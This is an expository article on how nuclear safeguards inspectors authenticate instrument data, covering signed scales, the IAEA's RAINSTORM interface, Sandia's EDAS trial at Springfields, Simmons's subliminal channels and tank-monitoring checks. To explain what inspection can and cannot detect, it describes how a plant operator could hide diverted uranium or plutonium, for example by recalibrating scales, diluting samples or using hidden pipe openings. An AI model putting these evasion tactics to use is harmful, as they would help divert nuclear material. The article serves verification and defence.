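According to *Rainbox Data Security Device*, some developers built authentication and encryption directly into new instruments, but experience showed that this was not always desirable. The IAEA also buys more and more commercial instruments, which usually lack these functions. The United States therefore funded the Rainbox, a low-cost security device that can connect to any instrument. An add-on device is cheaper and easier to replace, but data travel unsigned along the cable between the instrument and the device, so an enclosure has to protect that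 cable.

### A drum on a scale

Suppose an operator declares that a drum of uranium powder weighs 320 kg. Someone has removed 20 kg, so the drum now weighs 300 kg, but the operator wants the IAEA to receive a record of 320 kg. The scale signs its readings with a key the operator doesn't have.

| What the operator does | What the signed record reveals | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 300 to 320 on the network | The signature check fails | Nothing else needed |
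| Sends last month's record, from when the drum was full | Valid signature, old time and number | Nothing else needed |
| Sends a record from a different scale | Valid signature, wrong identifier | Nothing else needed |
| Deletes the record | A gap in the running numbers | The declared schedule of weighings |
| Rests a 20 kg steel block on the platform | Nothing | A camera over the scale |
| Sets the load cell to read 6.7 per cent high | Nothing | A test with the inspector's own weights |
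| Puts a full drum in the place of the depleted one | Nothing | A seal or a unique mark on each drum |
| Replaces the missing powder with 20 kg of sand | Nothing | A sample or a radiation measurement |
| Feeds a false voltage into the cable before signing | Nothing | An enclosure around the cable |

The first four tricks concern the record. The last five concern what the scale weighed or how it turned the load into a number, so the signature is valid and the record is what the instrument produced. The inspector can prove to anyone that this scale reported 320 kg at this time, even though the drum is 20 kg short.

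The same is true of radiation detectors. Tolk and Zendel consider an adversary who can place radiation sources or shielding near a detector to influence its measurement, and who can build complex sources for this purpose. Cryptography cannot protect against this, because the detector correctly reports the radiation that reaches it.

### What each side wanted from a monitoring station

People other than inspectors also had an interest in what an instrument transmits. Simmons worked on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, for which one country would place unattended seismic stations on another's territory to detect underground explosions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes how the laboratory built such a station in under 18 months in the late 1970s.

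The country that receives the data (the monitor) wants records that the country hosting the station (the host) can't forge. The host wants to read everything the station sends out of its territory, because a sealed foreign box could transmit much more than seismic data. Encrypting the messages would satisfy the monitor but keep the host from reading them, while sending them unencrypted and without authentication would let the host forge them.

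Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, reviews the solution, which he calls authentication without secrecy. The station adds agreed digits to each message and encrypts the whole block. The monitor decrypts it and checks for those digits. In his example, the station adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message, so only $2^{48}$ of the $2^{64}$ possible blocks decrypt to a message with the zeros in place. A forger who doesn't know the encryption key can only guess, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

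The host needs a key to read the blocks. With a single-key cipher, the host could also use that key to forge blocks, so it can have the key only after the exchange and has to trust the monitor until then. With a two-key cipher, the monitor can hand over the decryption key in advance. The host can then check that each block contains only the expected message before forwarding it, but can't work out the encryption key it would need to forge one.

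This meets both demands in principle, but the host's check is weaker than it looks, because the host can only compare the message with what it already expects. That may be easy for a block that reports "drum 14, 300 kg", but it would be much harder for a stream of seismic readings, since the last digits of each reading are mostly noise. A host without its own seismometer beside the station would struggle to tell real noise from a coded message.

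### The hidden channel

Simmons then found a way to cheat even a host who knows exactly what the message should be. The station's designers could secretly give it two encryption keys, chosen so that the host's decryption key turns the output of either one into the same correct message. The host decrypts the block, finds the message it expected, and forwards the block. But the monitor can test which key the station used, and that choice carries one bit, 0 or 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It weakens security somewhat, because it doubles the number of acceptable blocks and so raises a forger's odds to 1 in 32,768.

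Digital signatures made the channel far larger. In the scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed, the signer has a secret key $u$ and publishes a prime $p$, a base $\omega$ and the value $\omega^u$. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random number $r$ and calculates a pair $(a, b)$:

$$a = \omega^{r} \bmod p, \qquad m \equiv u a + r b \pmod{p-1}$$

Anyone can check the pair by testing whether $(\omega^{u})^{a}\, a^{b} \equiv \omega^{m} \pmod p$. Nothing in the check depends on where $r$ came from. So the signer can use a secret message $m^*$ in place of the random number, and a receiver who knows $u$ can recover it (as long as $b$ has an inverse modulo $p-1$):

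$$m^* \equiv b^{-1}(m - u a) \pmod{p-1}$$

With the toy values $p = 23$, $\omega = 5$ and $u = 3$, an open message of 10 and a hidden message of 7 give the signature $(17, 13)$. The signature passes the public check, and a receiver who knows $u$ can recover the 7 from it. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who sees the signature has no practical way to tell that $r$ wasn't random. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

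The receiver in this version has to know the signing key, so it could also forge the station's records. A monitor might accept that for its own use, but it couldn't then use the records to convince anyone else. Smaller channels don't require the receiver to know the key. A device can try random numbers until the last few bits of $a$ match the message, though each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts.

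*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of subliminal channels to 1978. The United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would have carried signatures that the United States could not forge, but Simmons realized that the signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so even a couple of hidden bits per message would soon have revealed which silos held missiles.

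ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) adds that the US National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. The blog's only source was Simmons's later account, so the story of the 1978 dispute rests largely on one participant's memory, though the mathematics does not depend on it.

The agency was probably right about this particular trick. The channel exists because one message has many valid signatures and the device chooses among them. A scheme that allows only one valid signature per message removes that choice, and cryptographers later designed systems for treaty verification that they could prove free of subliminal channels in the signature. The device could still hide information in the timing of its messages or in the noisy digits of its readings.

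Simmons gave a broader answer to mutual distrust in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), which proposed linking two or more private authentication channels so that each party would have to trust only the part it contributed. No data would be secret from anyone. Nobody could forge a record unless all the parties colluded, and an outside arbiter could verify that a record was genuine. After nearly two decades of work, he called this a complete technical solution. It is complete only if, as he assumed, the parties cheat by manipulating the data and not by deceiving the sensor. In the example of the drum, it would stop the first four tricks and none of the others.

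### What the IAEA's instruments do now

The IAEA's problem resembles the one Simmons studied, with the State as host, and its instruments began to use cryptography as they became digital. Nuclear Engineering International describes how, in the 1990s, the IAEA was replacing analogue video with digital cameras and field-testing systems from France, the United States and Germany. Data sent over unsecured paths had to be authenticated. In a demonstration in Switzerland, two digital cameras sent authenticated and encrypted images by satellite to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, along with data from two electronic seals. One electronic seal of the period had its circuits embedded in a mixture of epoxy and ceramic that X-rays could not easily penetrate, to make its design harder to work out. It also recorded every battery change as a tamper event.

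Remote monitoring then grew steadily. Poland and colleagues count 263 remotely connected systems in August 2011, which together sent 3.5 gigabytes a day to IAEA offices in Vienna, Tokyo and Toronto. In a 2016 issue of its *Bulletin*, the IAEA reported having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and said the data they collect are encrypted.

With so many kinds of instrument, the IAEA needed a common interface. It began to define one, called RAINSTORM (Real-time And INtegrated STream-Oriented Remote Monitoring), in 2012, and in 2013 it published the requirements for all new instruments capable of remote monitoring (Brunhuber and Morgan, 2014, *Evolution of RAINSTORM*). Compliant instruments deliver their data over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. HTTP already has useful features, such as compression and the ability to request only part of a file, which helps when a connection fails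 halfway through.

RAINSTORM's security relies on a public-key infrastructure, in which an authority certifies which public key belongs to which device. Brunhuber and Morgan, both of the IAEA, call this "far superior" to pre-shared keys, where the instrument and the IAEA hold the same secret. The advantage comes more from where the secrets are kept than from stronger ciphers, since a good single-key cipher is very hard to break. A thief who stole the IAEA's copies of the pre-shared keys could forge records from every instrument, whereas with key pairs the IAEA stores only public keys, which are useless for forgery.

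By 2014 several instruments under development or in field tests complied with RAINSTORM, including an array of electronic seals, a uranium enrichment monitor and a laser system for checking containment. The IAEA's new generation of cameras was then only "compatible" with it. Five years later, Finch and colleagues listed the cameras among the compliant equipment.

### Encryption and what it hides

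Signing data doesn't hide them, so the IAEA also encrypts them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this protects the State's confidentiality, since pictures from inside a nuclear plant should not be open to anyone who intercepts them. Tolk and Zendel are also concerned about the operator, and treat all data that leave an enclosure unencrypted as already shared with the other side.

An operator who learns the inspector's result before declaring its own can exploit the error in the measurement. Suppose a drum weighs 300.0 kg and the inspector's scale, accurate to 0.2 kg, shows 300.2. An operator who knows this can remove 0.2 kg of powder, declare the original 300.0 and expect the inspector to find nothing unusual. If the scale had shown 299.8, the same theft would have doubled the apparent difference, so the operator would wait for another drum. Over thousands of drums, the operator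 could remove a good deal of material this way.

Encryption also doesn't conceal that an instrument has sent something. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, an operator can walk towards the sensor while monitoring the cable or electromagnetic emissions, and learn how close they can get before it reacts. Tolk and Zendel therefore require the system to disguise the trigger signal. Sending dummy signals at random times would be one way to do this.

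These measures are hard to reconcile with the host's demand in Simmons's problem. A State that accepts an encrypted link can't read what leaves its territory, so it has to rely on the IAEA's assurances and on whatever inspection of the equipment the parties have agreed. States have accepted this in practice, but they are in a different position from a Cold War rival because the IAEA is an international body to which they have already promised the information. Encryption would still make checking harder for a State that worried about foreign-built equipment, and much of the IAEA's equipment does come from national laboratories because the agency has no research budget of its own.

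### Sign and forward

If several parties need the same reading, one device can sign it and send a separate copy to each. Poland and colleagues call this "sign and forward". Their device has a small computer that reads the sensor, signs the data and transmits them to each party. It encrypts the IAEA's copy, while the operator typically gets an unencrypted copy for use in the plant.

The outputs pass through optoisolators, components that carry a signal across a gap as light. Each party can receive data from the device but can't send anything back into it. An operator therefore can't use its data connection to alter the sensor's readings before they are signed, and the IAEA can't use its connection to explore the plant's network. The device logs the raw data on a memory card, which an inspector can collect if transmission fails. Each transmitter also has its own memory on the far side of the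 one-way barrier, so the IAEA can request a missing message again without sending anything to the sensor.

The arrangement still lets the operator see the weight before making its declaration, which Tolk and Zendel want to prevent. Poland and colleagues accept that this is unavoidable when the plant needs the reading to run its process. They say the parties must then specify additional measures, but they don't name any. They had tested their prototype only on the bench, and expected to try it with an accountancy scale at a production plant in 2013. The Enhanced Data Authentication System, which copies the signal of an operator's instrument, came closer to use in a real plant.

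### Who makes and keeps the keys

The scheme assumes an adversary who knows everything except the keys, so its security depends on how well the keys are protected. RAINSTORM instruments can keep the private key in a separate piece of hardware, the Universal Instrument Token, which protects it better than ordinary memory would. The token also does the heavy calculations that a small instrument would do slowly. Brunhuber and Morgan's abstract does not specify who generates the key.

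If the token generates its own key pair and releases only the public half, no copy of the private key exists outside the token. If a manufacturer generates the keys and loads them, the manufacturer or anyone who broke into its computers could have copies. If the IAEA generated the keys, it could keep them from the operator, but the operator could again claim that the IAEA had forged a record, which would weaken the main advantage of public-key signatures.

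The IAEA also has to link the key to the right instrument, because a signature proves only that the holder of a particular private key signed a record. Someone must confirm on the day of installation that the key with this number is in the scale under this seal. Poland and colleagues require an IAEA representative to be present at the installation. Otherwise, an operator could install a second device with its own valid key, and every later check would succeed.

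Keys and algorithms also become less secure over time. Simmons's 1985 paper reports that J. M. Pollard broke a signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir within a week of the conference where Simmons presented two hidden channels, one of them built on that scheme. Today's public-key signatures have held up far longer, but a large quantum computer could break the most common ones. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for signatures and key exchange designed to resist attacks by such computers. It is unclear whether the IAEA had begun to move its instruments to them by 2026.

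The rules for shared instruments make changing an algorithm slower than updating an office computer. The more urgent risk is probably to confidentiality, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted data from a plant today and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Inspectors worry less about old signatures, because a record forged twenty years later would have to replace the original already in the IAEA's archive.

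## Copying an operator's signal: the Enhanced Data Authentication System

Most scales in nuclear plants are commercial models that don't sign their readings. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) copies the data passing through the operator's cable and leaves the cable working as before. The device that Poland and colleagues designed would instead read the sensor itself and send a copy to each party, so the plant would depend on that device for its own data. Sandia developed EDAS with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (its scientific service) and its energy directorate (which runs Euratom's inspections).

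The partners drafted their first agreement in June 2006 and demonstrated the idea to IAEA representatives in April 2010 at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. The equipment was a small industrial computer and an off-the-shelf cable splitter, which together copied, signed and encrypted the data from a scale, a pressure sensor and a laser rangefinder (Ross, Baldwin and colleagues, *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, 2010). The copy was accurate, but few operators would have wanted the splitter in their plant. Thomas notes in a 2012 Sandia presentation, *Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, that the splitter was not fail-safe, so a fault on the inspectors' side might have disturbed the plant's signal.

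### What each side wanted

In June 2012 the partners worked out the operator's requirements at Springfields, a Westinghouse plant near Preston in north-west England that makes nuclear fuel. They already had a list from the inspectors. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (2013), set out both:

| The inspector wants | The operator wants |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the copy matches the original bit for bit | Non-interference: the box never drops, delays or alters data on the line |
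| Completeness: the copy includes every message, in both directions | A bypass: staff can take the box out of the line at any time, for any reason |
| Authenticity: the data come from the agreed point, unchanged | A benign device: the inspector can't send anything to the sensor |
| Meaning: the inspector can interpret the data as the operator does | Conformity with any standards the instrument has to meet |
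| Confidentiality: outsiders can't read the data | Fail-safety: if the box fails, the plant's signal continues |

Thomas and colleagues call non-interference "the single overriding requirement" on the operator's side. This conflicts with some of what inspectors want, because the copy can't be complete if the operator can remove the box whenever it likes. Inspectors need at least to know when the box was disconnected.

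Non-interference also conflicts with accuracy. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (2014) that the two ends of a serial cable run on separate clocks, which drift apart, so a receiver will occasionally misread a bit. The box could therefore misread a bit that the operator's computer read correctly. A wrong bit in the last digit of a weight hardly matters, but in a barcode it can turn a P into a Q. Ethernet and USB connections can correct such errors, but a box that must not interfere can't take part in the correction. The signature doesn't catch the error, because the box signs the bit after misreading it. The chip's manufacturer put the probability of such an error at much less than 1 per cent even in the worst case, and the testers couldn't produce one in several months of trying.

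### Inside the junction box

The prototype is a plastic box of 9.5 by 6 by 4 cm with a nine-pin connector at each end. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) describes how one connector takes the cable from the instrument and the other takes the cable to the operator's control computer. Each wire runs unbroken across a circuit board between the two, so the operator's signal gets through even when the box has no power.

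A branch off the operator's line passes through a resistor, which limits the current that the inspectors' electronics can draw. A receiver chip turns the voltages into zeros and ones. The bits then cross an isolation barrier, a chip that passes data through an insulating layer. Buffers on the chip let data move only away from the operator's line. An isolated supply powers the few parts on the operator's side, so a surge should not reach the line through the power connection. Tests showed that the operator's equipment would still recognize the signal if the receiver chip short-circuited.

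The inspectors' side of the barrier has a BeagleBone Black, a commercial computer the size of a credit card that runs Linux. Its software cannot interpret the bytes it receives, so it needs a rule for dividing them into packets. A barcode reader sends a short burst, whereas a laser rangefinder may transmit without pause. The installer therefore sets a size limit and a time limit, and the software closes a packet when it reaches either one. Badly chosen limits may split a single weight reading between two packets, but the inspectors' computer can put it back together.

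The software adds the time, the box's identification number, the direction the data were travelling and a packet number. It signs the packet, encrypts it and sends it to the inspectors' computer, which decrypts it, checks the signature and stores the contents. Because the box copies data travelling in both directions, the inspectors also receive any command the control computer sends to the instrument along that cable. The box also sends regular heartbeat messages so that inspectors can tell whether it has failed or nobody has weighed anything that day.

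Ross and colleagues preferred public-key signatures, which both sides can check. In the 2014 prototype, the box generates its own key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the inspectors' computer when the two connect.

Before the trial, Sandia fed simulated data through the box at up to 115,200 bits per second and compared the two streams byte by byte. It repeated the test with the box switched off and with the box removed. The Joint Research Centre handled electrical safety. According to the test paper by Thomas and colleagues, the prototypes passed every test. The 2013 plan had also included tamper scenarios in which each side would try to manipulate the other's data. Sandia's list of tests for 2014 includes an attempt to send data from the box into the operator's line, but no attempt by an operator to falsify the inspectors' copy. The paper leaves any vulnerability assessment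 to an inspectorate that might want to adopt the device.

### Nine months at Springfields

The 2012 plan was to put the system on a weighing station for drums of uranium dioxide. The partners later chose a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, enter and leave the site. They put one box on the cable from the barcode scanner that identified each cylinder and another on the output of the weighing equipment. Both boxes sent their data to a Euratom computer at the plant. The data were then processed by RADAR, the software that Euratom's inspectors normally use to review data from unattended instruments.

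The trial ran from March to November 2015 (Thomas 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*). *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, gives the results. The boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events, about five a day in total, and every copy matched the operator's data. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

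A perfect score on 1,361 events is a good result, but it can't rule out a rare error. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in $n$ attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence, which is 0.22 per cent here. The test could easily have missed an error that misreads a bit once in several thousand events.

The match was with the operator's recorded data, not its formal declarations. The team had planned to use the declarations and the inspectors' notes for a second task, reconstructing cylinder movements from the two data streams. This is difficult because, as Thomas and colleagues explain in the test paper, a single record does not show whether the cylinder is arriving or leaving, whether it is full, whether it is a new cylinder or a repeat weighing, or even what is on the scale.

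A longer record answers some of these questions. Suppose a barcode appears in April with a weight of 2,900 kg and again in May with 650 kg. The inspector can infer that the cylinder came in full, stayed about a month and left nearly empty, and that the plant kept about 2,250 kg of hexafluoride. With enough cylinders, this gives a fairly good estimate of how much material the plant processes and which cylinders are on site. Thomas and colleagues report that they could correlate the two streams of trial data into a fuller account of activity at the portal, though this result is less definite than the perfect match. They had also warned that operators might consider such totals sensitive, even if no single reading is.

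### The bytes on the cable and the weight on the scale

Ross and colleagues had wanted to copy the data as close to the sensor as possible, ideally on the chip that acquires the measurement. At Springfields the branch point was further from the sensor. The scale sent its readings continuously to a weighing terminal, a control unit made by Mettler Toledo, and the box copied only the terminal's output. According to the test paper, there are "various considerations" in choosing a branch point, and the team agreed this one with the operator.

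This choice meant that a weighing the plant's own system never requested would have left no trace in the inspectors' copy, because the terminal sent a weight only when that system requested one. It also left the load cell, the terminal's settings and the cable between them on the operator's side of the branch.

The copy therefore has the same limit as a scale that signs its own readings. It accurately records the data sent over the cable, but that data may not match the weight on the scale. Suppose a cylinder weighs 2,850 kg and someone wants to record it as 2,900 kg. If they change the number in the control computer, the inspectors' copy still shows 2,850. If they set the terminal to read 50 kg too high, both the computer and the copy show 2,900.

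Even authentic bytes need interpreting. *AS41* (Thomas and Hymel, 2016), a presentation named after the project's second agreement, says that what the bytes mean "must be determined separately". The 2013 paper by Thomas and colleagues gives the deliberately exaggerated example of a plant that reads "on" as "off" and "off" as "on". An inspector could receive every message correctly and get the state of the plant backwards. In practice, inspectors learn the format from the operator, so they need to test it against something they have seen for themselves, such as a weighing they attended.

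The copy is still useful because it fixes the operator's figures at the moment of weighing. A plant can no longer wait months, until it knows what its books have to show, before deciding which weights to change. It has to falsify the reading before the signal branches and then keep every later reading of that cylinder consistent with the false one. The copy also records weighings when no inspector is present. Euratom's scheduled inspections at Springfields took up a few days a month. If inspectors were there three days in thirty and the weighings were evenly spread, they could have witnessed about 66 of the 663.

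Thomas's 2016 presentation says that the system is "not to replace independent safeguards instruments". It would complement them by giving inspectors more information about the plant, which helps when they have to explain an anomaly or when one of their own instruments fails. The presentation suggests using it where there is no room for a second instrument, as on cranes and scales, or where a second instrument would cost too much. Inspectors are least likely to have independent data to compare with the copied signal in those places, so they would probably rely on the system more than its developers intended.

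Thomas also suggests that inspectors could connect a box to the configuration port of their own equipment in a plant to record any changes to its settings or firmware. A box on the configuration port of the operator's weighing terminal might catch the 50 kg trick in the same way, if the change was made through that port rather than by hand at the terminal or load cell.

### What the trial exposed

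The EDAS boxes copied everything correctly at Springfields, but *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists several defects that only a dishonest plant would exploit.

The clock reset whenever the box lost power. The box would then sign correct weights with wrong times, and inspectors would have trouble matching the weights to a camera image or a declared movement.

The box also could not detect that someone had unplugged the operator's cable, a limitation that Thomas and colleagues had already acknowledged in their 2014 design paper. The box would still be working and sending heartbeats, so to inspectors a bypass would look the same as a period with no activity at the portal. The operator had good reasons for requesting the bypass, but could also have used it to weigh a cylinder unobserved. The box also copied at most four signals, and it could not detect data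 on conductors in the cable that the instrument normally left unused.

Hymel and Thomas add that the cryptography could be improved, but give no details. One likely weakness is the way the prototype delivered its public key. The design paper doesn't explain how the inspectors' computer would distinguish the box's key from one someone else sent over the same cable.

The most serious defect was the lack of a tamper-indicating enclosure for the keys. Anyone who opened the plastic box unnoticed could have copied the private key and signed any weights they liked. In 2010, Ross and colleagues planned to add tamper detection to the next prototype, but the boxes at Springfields still lacked it five years later. This defect alone would probably have kept the device out of routine use under the IAEA's rules for shared equipment.

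Sandia's third version addresses each of these points. Its battery-backed clock is accurate to five parts per million, or less than three minutes a year. It sends separate types of message for a disconnected cable and for any activity on the spare wires. A new key agreement method protects against an attacker who can alter messages as well as read them. A dedicated chip does the cryptography, and sensors check for an opened case and for abnormal voltage or temperature. The tamper circuit can destroy the key in about 50 microseconds. The signing keys are shorter than before, at 233 bits instead of 283, though Hymel and Thomas still consider that sufficient.

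These changes are cheap. At the prices Hymel and Thomas give for a batch of ten, the parts for one box cost about $267 in the second version and about $366 in the third. The $150 enclosure is the largest single item in both. The new clock, its battery and the battery holder cost less than $8 together, the cryptographic chip $70, and a hardware source of random numbers $15. The figures leave out labour, installation and the visits inspectors would have to make to examine the enclosure. Those visits would probably cost more than the box within a year or two.

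### After the trial

In December 2016 Sandia was testing the third version and talking to companies that already worked in safeguards. Hymel and Thomas report that one vendor was evaluating the system under a trial licence, and that the next step would be a non-exclusive licence to make it. There was some reason to expect customers, because in its research plan for 2012 to 2023 the IAEA had called for secure, minimally intrusive ways to use operators' instruments and rated the need as highly urgent.

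Sandia completed a new version of the software, *Enhanced Data Authentication System v. 2.0* (2017), and filed for a full patent in November 2017. The patent, *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods* (2020), lists Thomas, Hymel and Baldwin as inventors and covers many uses outside nuclear plants, including bank transactions, stock trades and intercepted communications. Sandia National Laboratories' page of the same title describes the invention as a way to secure data from old instruments in working plants.

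It isn't clear whether any company later sold the system or any inspectorate adopted it. The last firm evidence of commercial interest is the vendor's evaluation in 2016, and the only documented use in a working plant is the nine-month trial at Springfields. That trial is good evidence that inspectors can copy an operator's data without disturbing the plant, but it provides no evidence of how well the device would resist an operator who wanted to deceive them.

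## Checking operator data against calibration, samples and other readings

Inspectors often have to use operator data that were not signed at the sensor. They can still check the data against other evidence, such as a calibration they watched, a sample they analysed or the record of the next tank. The check is worth little if the operator could have altered or predicted that evidence.

### Twenty-five charts or one database

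At the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant (known as WAK, from its German name), inspectors compared readings from different tanks by hand. Strip-chart recorders drew each tank's readings on a moving roll of paper, and inspectors, on duty or on call around the clock, wrote down events from the charts of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson judge that coordinating a false record across several recorders by hand would have taken great effort, and they don't report that anyone tried it.

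Their judgement assumes several things about the plant and the inspectors. Solution that leaves one tank has to arrive in another, so one false curve needs matching false curves elsewhere. The recorders have to be separate machines, so that a forger must interfere with each one at the right moment. Inspectors have to see the charts while the pens are moving, since a chart they see a week later could be a redrawn copy. They also have to know what normal operation looks like, as they did at Karlsruhe, partly because the plant was small, handling about 30 tonnes of fuel a year.

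In a digital plant the recorders are no longer separate, so a program that falsifies one tank's readings can falsify its neighbours' with almost no extra effort. *Data Validation and Security for Reprocessing* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2008) describes a simple forgery in a hypothetical plant. Flow meters send readings to a central server, which stores them in spreadsheet files. Someone changes a few values before the plant sends the files to the national authority, and small amounts of nuclear material can then disappear.

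Cipiti and colleagues would prevent this by signing the readings inside a sealed enclosure. Where inspectors can't do that, they need at least one fact that the forger's program doesn't control.

### Watching the calibration

One such fact is the shape of the tank. At Rokkasho, the large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, instruments measure the liquid in a tank by blowing air down a dip tube and recording the pressure needed to push bubbles out at the bottom. With $\rho$ for the liquid's density, $g$ for gravity and $h$ for the depth of liquid above the end of the tube:

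$$p = \rho g h, \qquad V = f(h)$$

A second tube that ends at a different height gives the density. The function $f$, which turns depth into volume, depends on the tank's walls and everything inside it, so somebody has to measure it by adding known quantities of liquid from a measuring vessel and recording the pressure after each one. If $f$ is wrong, every volume later calculated from it is wrong, even if the pressure readings are genuine.

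Rokkasho's operator had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. According to Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010), the IAEA judged just under 100 of them relevant to safeguards and checked the more important ones more closely. For the less important vessels, it took the operator's calibration data and worked out its own equations. For the more important ones, inspectors witnessed at least one calibration pass and recorded the data themselves. The most important vessels had three passes under full inspection.

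In the lowest grade, the IAEA would notice if the operator had fitted a false equation to genuine data, but not if the data were false. Observing the calibration directly would let it detect false data too, as long as nobody changes the tank afterwards.

Testing also revealed an honest mistake in the tank for the first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Metal sheaths held the tank's dip tubes steady, but during trials before the plant handled radioactive material, air bubbles collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, even though it had already built an exact copy of the tank to study how it would behave.

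Repeating a calibration is harder because technicians often set up the original equipment inside cells that the plant later sealed due to radiation. Future checks will have to add liquid from accessible corridors, sometimes through different pipes, and the new route could cause a small shift in the results. Johnson and Ehinger recommend building permanent calibration equipment into future plants.

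### Surprise tests

Between calibrations, inspectors can test an operator's instruments without warning. At Rokkasho, the IAEA picks instruments at random, and an inspector checks them with a portable device under the agency's control. Because the choice is random, the operator has to keep every instrument accurate or be able to correct a falsified one before the inspector reaches it. Like a test with standard weights, this check does little against software that gives correct readings only while an inspector is present.

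The operator of the Fast Critical Assembly, a Japanese research facility, provided a computer-controlled portal monitor that checked what left the building. Rundquist and Watkins (1987), both of the IAEA, explained in *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System* that giving every component credible tamper indication would cost far too much. Sandia, the IAEA and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute instead designed controllers that set off critical sensors at random times, as *Authentication System for use at the Fast Critical Assembly (FCA)* describes. Each controller keeps its own log with dates and times, so an inspector can check whether the operator's system recorded the same events.

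If the operator's computer suppresses alarms, some of the simulated ones will be missing too. The method works only if the computer can't tell simulated alarms from real ones. Otherwise, it could record every simulated alarm and suppress real ones.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) extends the idea to radiation detectors. It adapts a method from software testing, in which testers feed a system many varied inputs and look for differences in its responses. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray spectrometer, the method detected two types of tampering while allowing for the normal random variation in radiation counts. The paper mainly concerns nuclear warhead inspections, but suggests that the method could also be used for safeguards.

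### Comparing a tank with its neighbours

Inspectors at Rokkasho use software to do what their predecessors at Karlsruhe did with charts. It receives readings from the IAEA's own pressure instruments on 12 tanks and copies of the operator's signals from 80 others. For each tank, it picks out events, such as filling and emptying, and compares them with reference patterns. Specialists call this auto-correlation. In cross-correlation, the software calculates how much solution left one tank and how much arrived in the next:

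$$\text{shipper-receiver difference} = V_{\text{sent}} - V_{\text{received}}$$

If the volume in one tank falls by 5.00 cubic metres and the next rises by 4.90, the software finds a difference of 100 litres. Some solution may have stayed in the pipes, the two tanks may have slightly different calibration errors, or someone may have removed solution. Pattern checks also depend on the plant repeating each operation the same way. Ehinger and Johnson draw this lesson from the smaller Tokai plant in Japan, where operators needed standard procedures that software could recognize.

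In the most important comparisons, one of the two tanks has authenticated instruments and the other does not. An operator who falsifies data from the unauthenticated tank must make it agree with data from the other tank, which the operator can't falsify. Suzuki (Japan Atomic Energy Agency) and Burr (Los Alamos National Laboratory) call this self-authentication in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities* (2009).

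Suzuki and Burr simulated four tanks in a row. Inspectors could trust the instruments on tanks 1 and 4, but not on tanks 2 and 3. Solution containing nitric acid, uranium and plutonium flowed through steadily, and equations based on conservation of mass predicted the solution's volume and density in each tank and the concentrations of the three substances. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with random measurement error to learn how far readings normally strayed from the predictions. They then simulated removing solution steadily from tank 2.

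When the stolen solution wasn't replaced, the volumes in tanks 2 and 3 looked abnormal. Topping up the tank with nitric acid to hide the loss made the volumes look normal, but the density and the concentrations of uranium and plutonium fell sharply below the predictions, so the loss still showed up in other measurements.

This result offers limited reassurance, because the abnormal readings were in tanks 2 and 3, which the operator could falsify. Tank 4, which inspectors could trust, showed no change in volume. Suzuki and Burr acknowledge that detection at the trusted tank becomes harder with more untrusted tanks before it, and that this kind of monitoring is not necessarily adequate for a long series of them. This is a serious limitation at Rokkasho, which has 80 such tanks.

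The results were better when the tanks passed solution on in batches, as buffer tanks in a real plant do. The researchers abruptly removed solution from tank 2 in four different ways, and each time the level in tank 4 was low enough to distinguish from random error.

Slow theft was much harder to find. Suzuki and Burr assumed a small, constant falsification in tank 2 and added up the shipper-receiver differences over 30 batches, representing a year. With only random error, the total drifted upwards between tanks 1 and 2 and between tanks 2 and 3 but stayed flat between tanks 3 and 4, which points to tank 2. Real instruments also have systematic errors, which stay the same from batch to batch but differ between tanks. When Suzuki and Burr included these errors, the total between tanks 3 and 4 drifted too. An inspector would see several drifts and have no good way to tell which, if any, came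 from theft.

They also modelled the inspector and operator as players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The simulated operator falsified more often at tank 3 than at the trusted tank 4. Giving it a stronger aversion to detection at the next tank did not reduce falsification at tank 3. They chose the payoffs themselves, so this is weak evidence about real operators. They call for further study before anyone relies on deterrence.

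### Samples

Tank levels show how much liquid is present but not how much plutonium is in it, so inspectors also need samples. At Rokkasho they take these through the operator's sampling system. The plant has 23 sampling benches, and each can draw from up to 24 vessels. A needle pierces the cap of an evacuated vial, and the vacuum pulls the solution in. Air pressure then pushes the vial, inside a cartridge called a jug, through aluminium pipes at 20 metres a second.

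Cipiti and colleagues describe how an operator could cheat in such a system. Staff build a hidden opening in the pipe, catch the jug on its way to the laboratory, dilute the sample slightly and send it on. The laboratory measures the diluted sample correctly, and the operator can remove a little plutonium from the process without the result revealing it.

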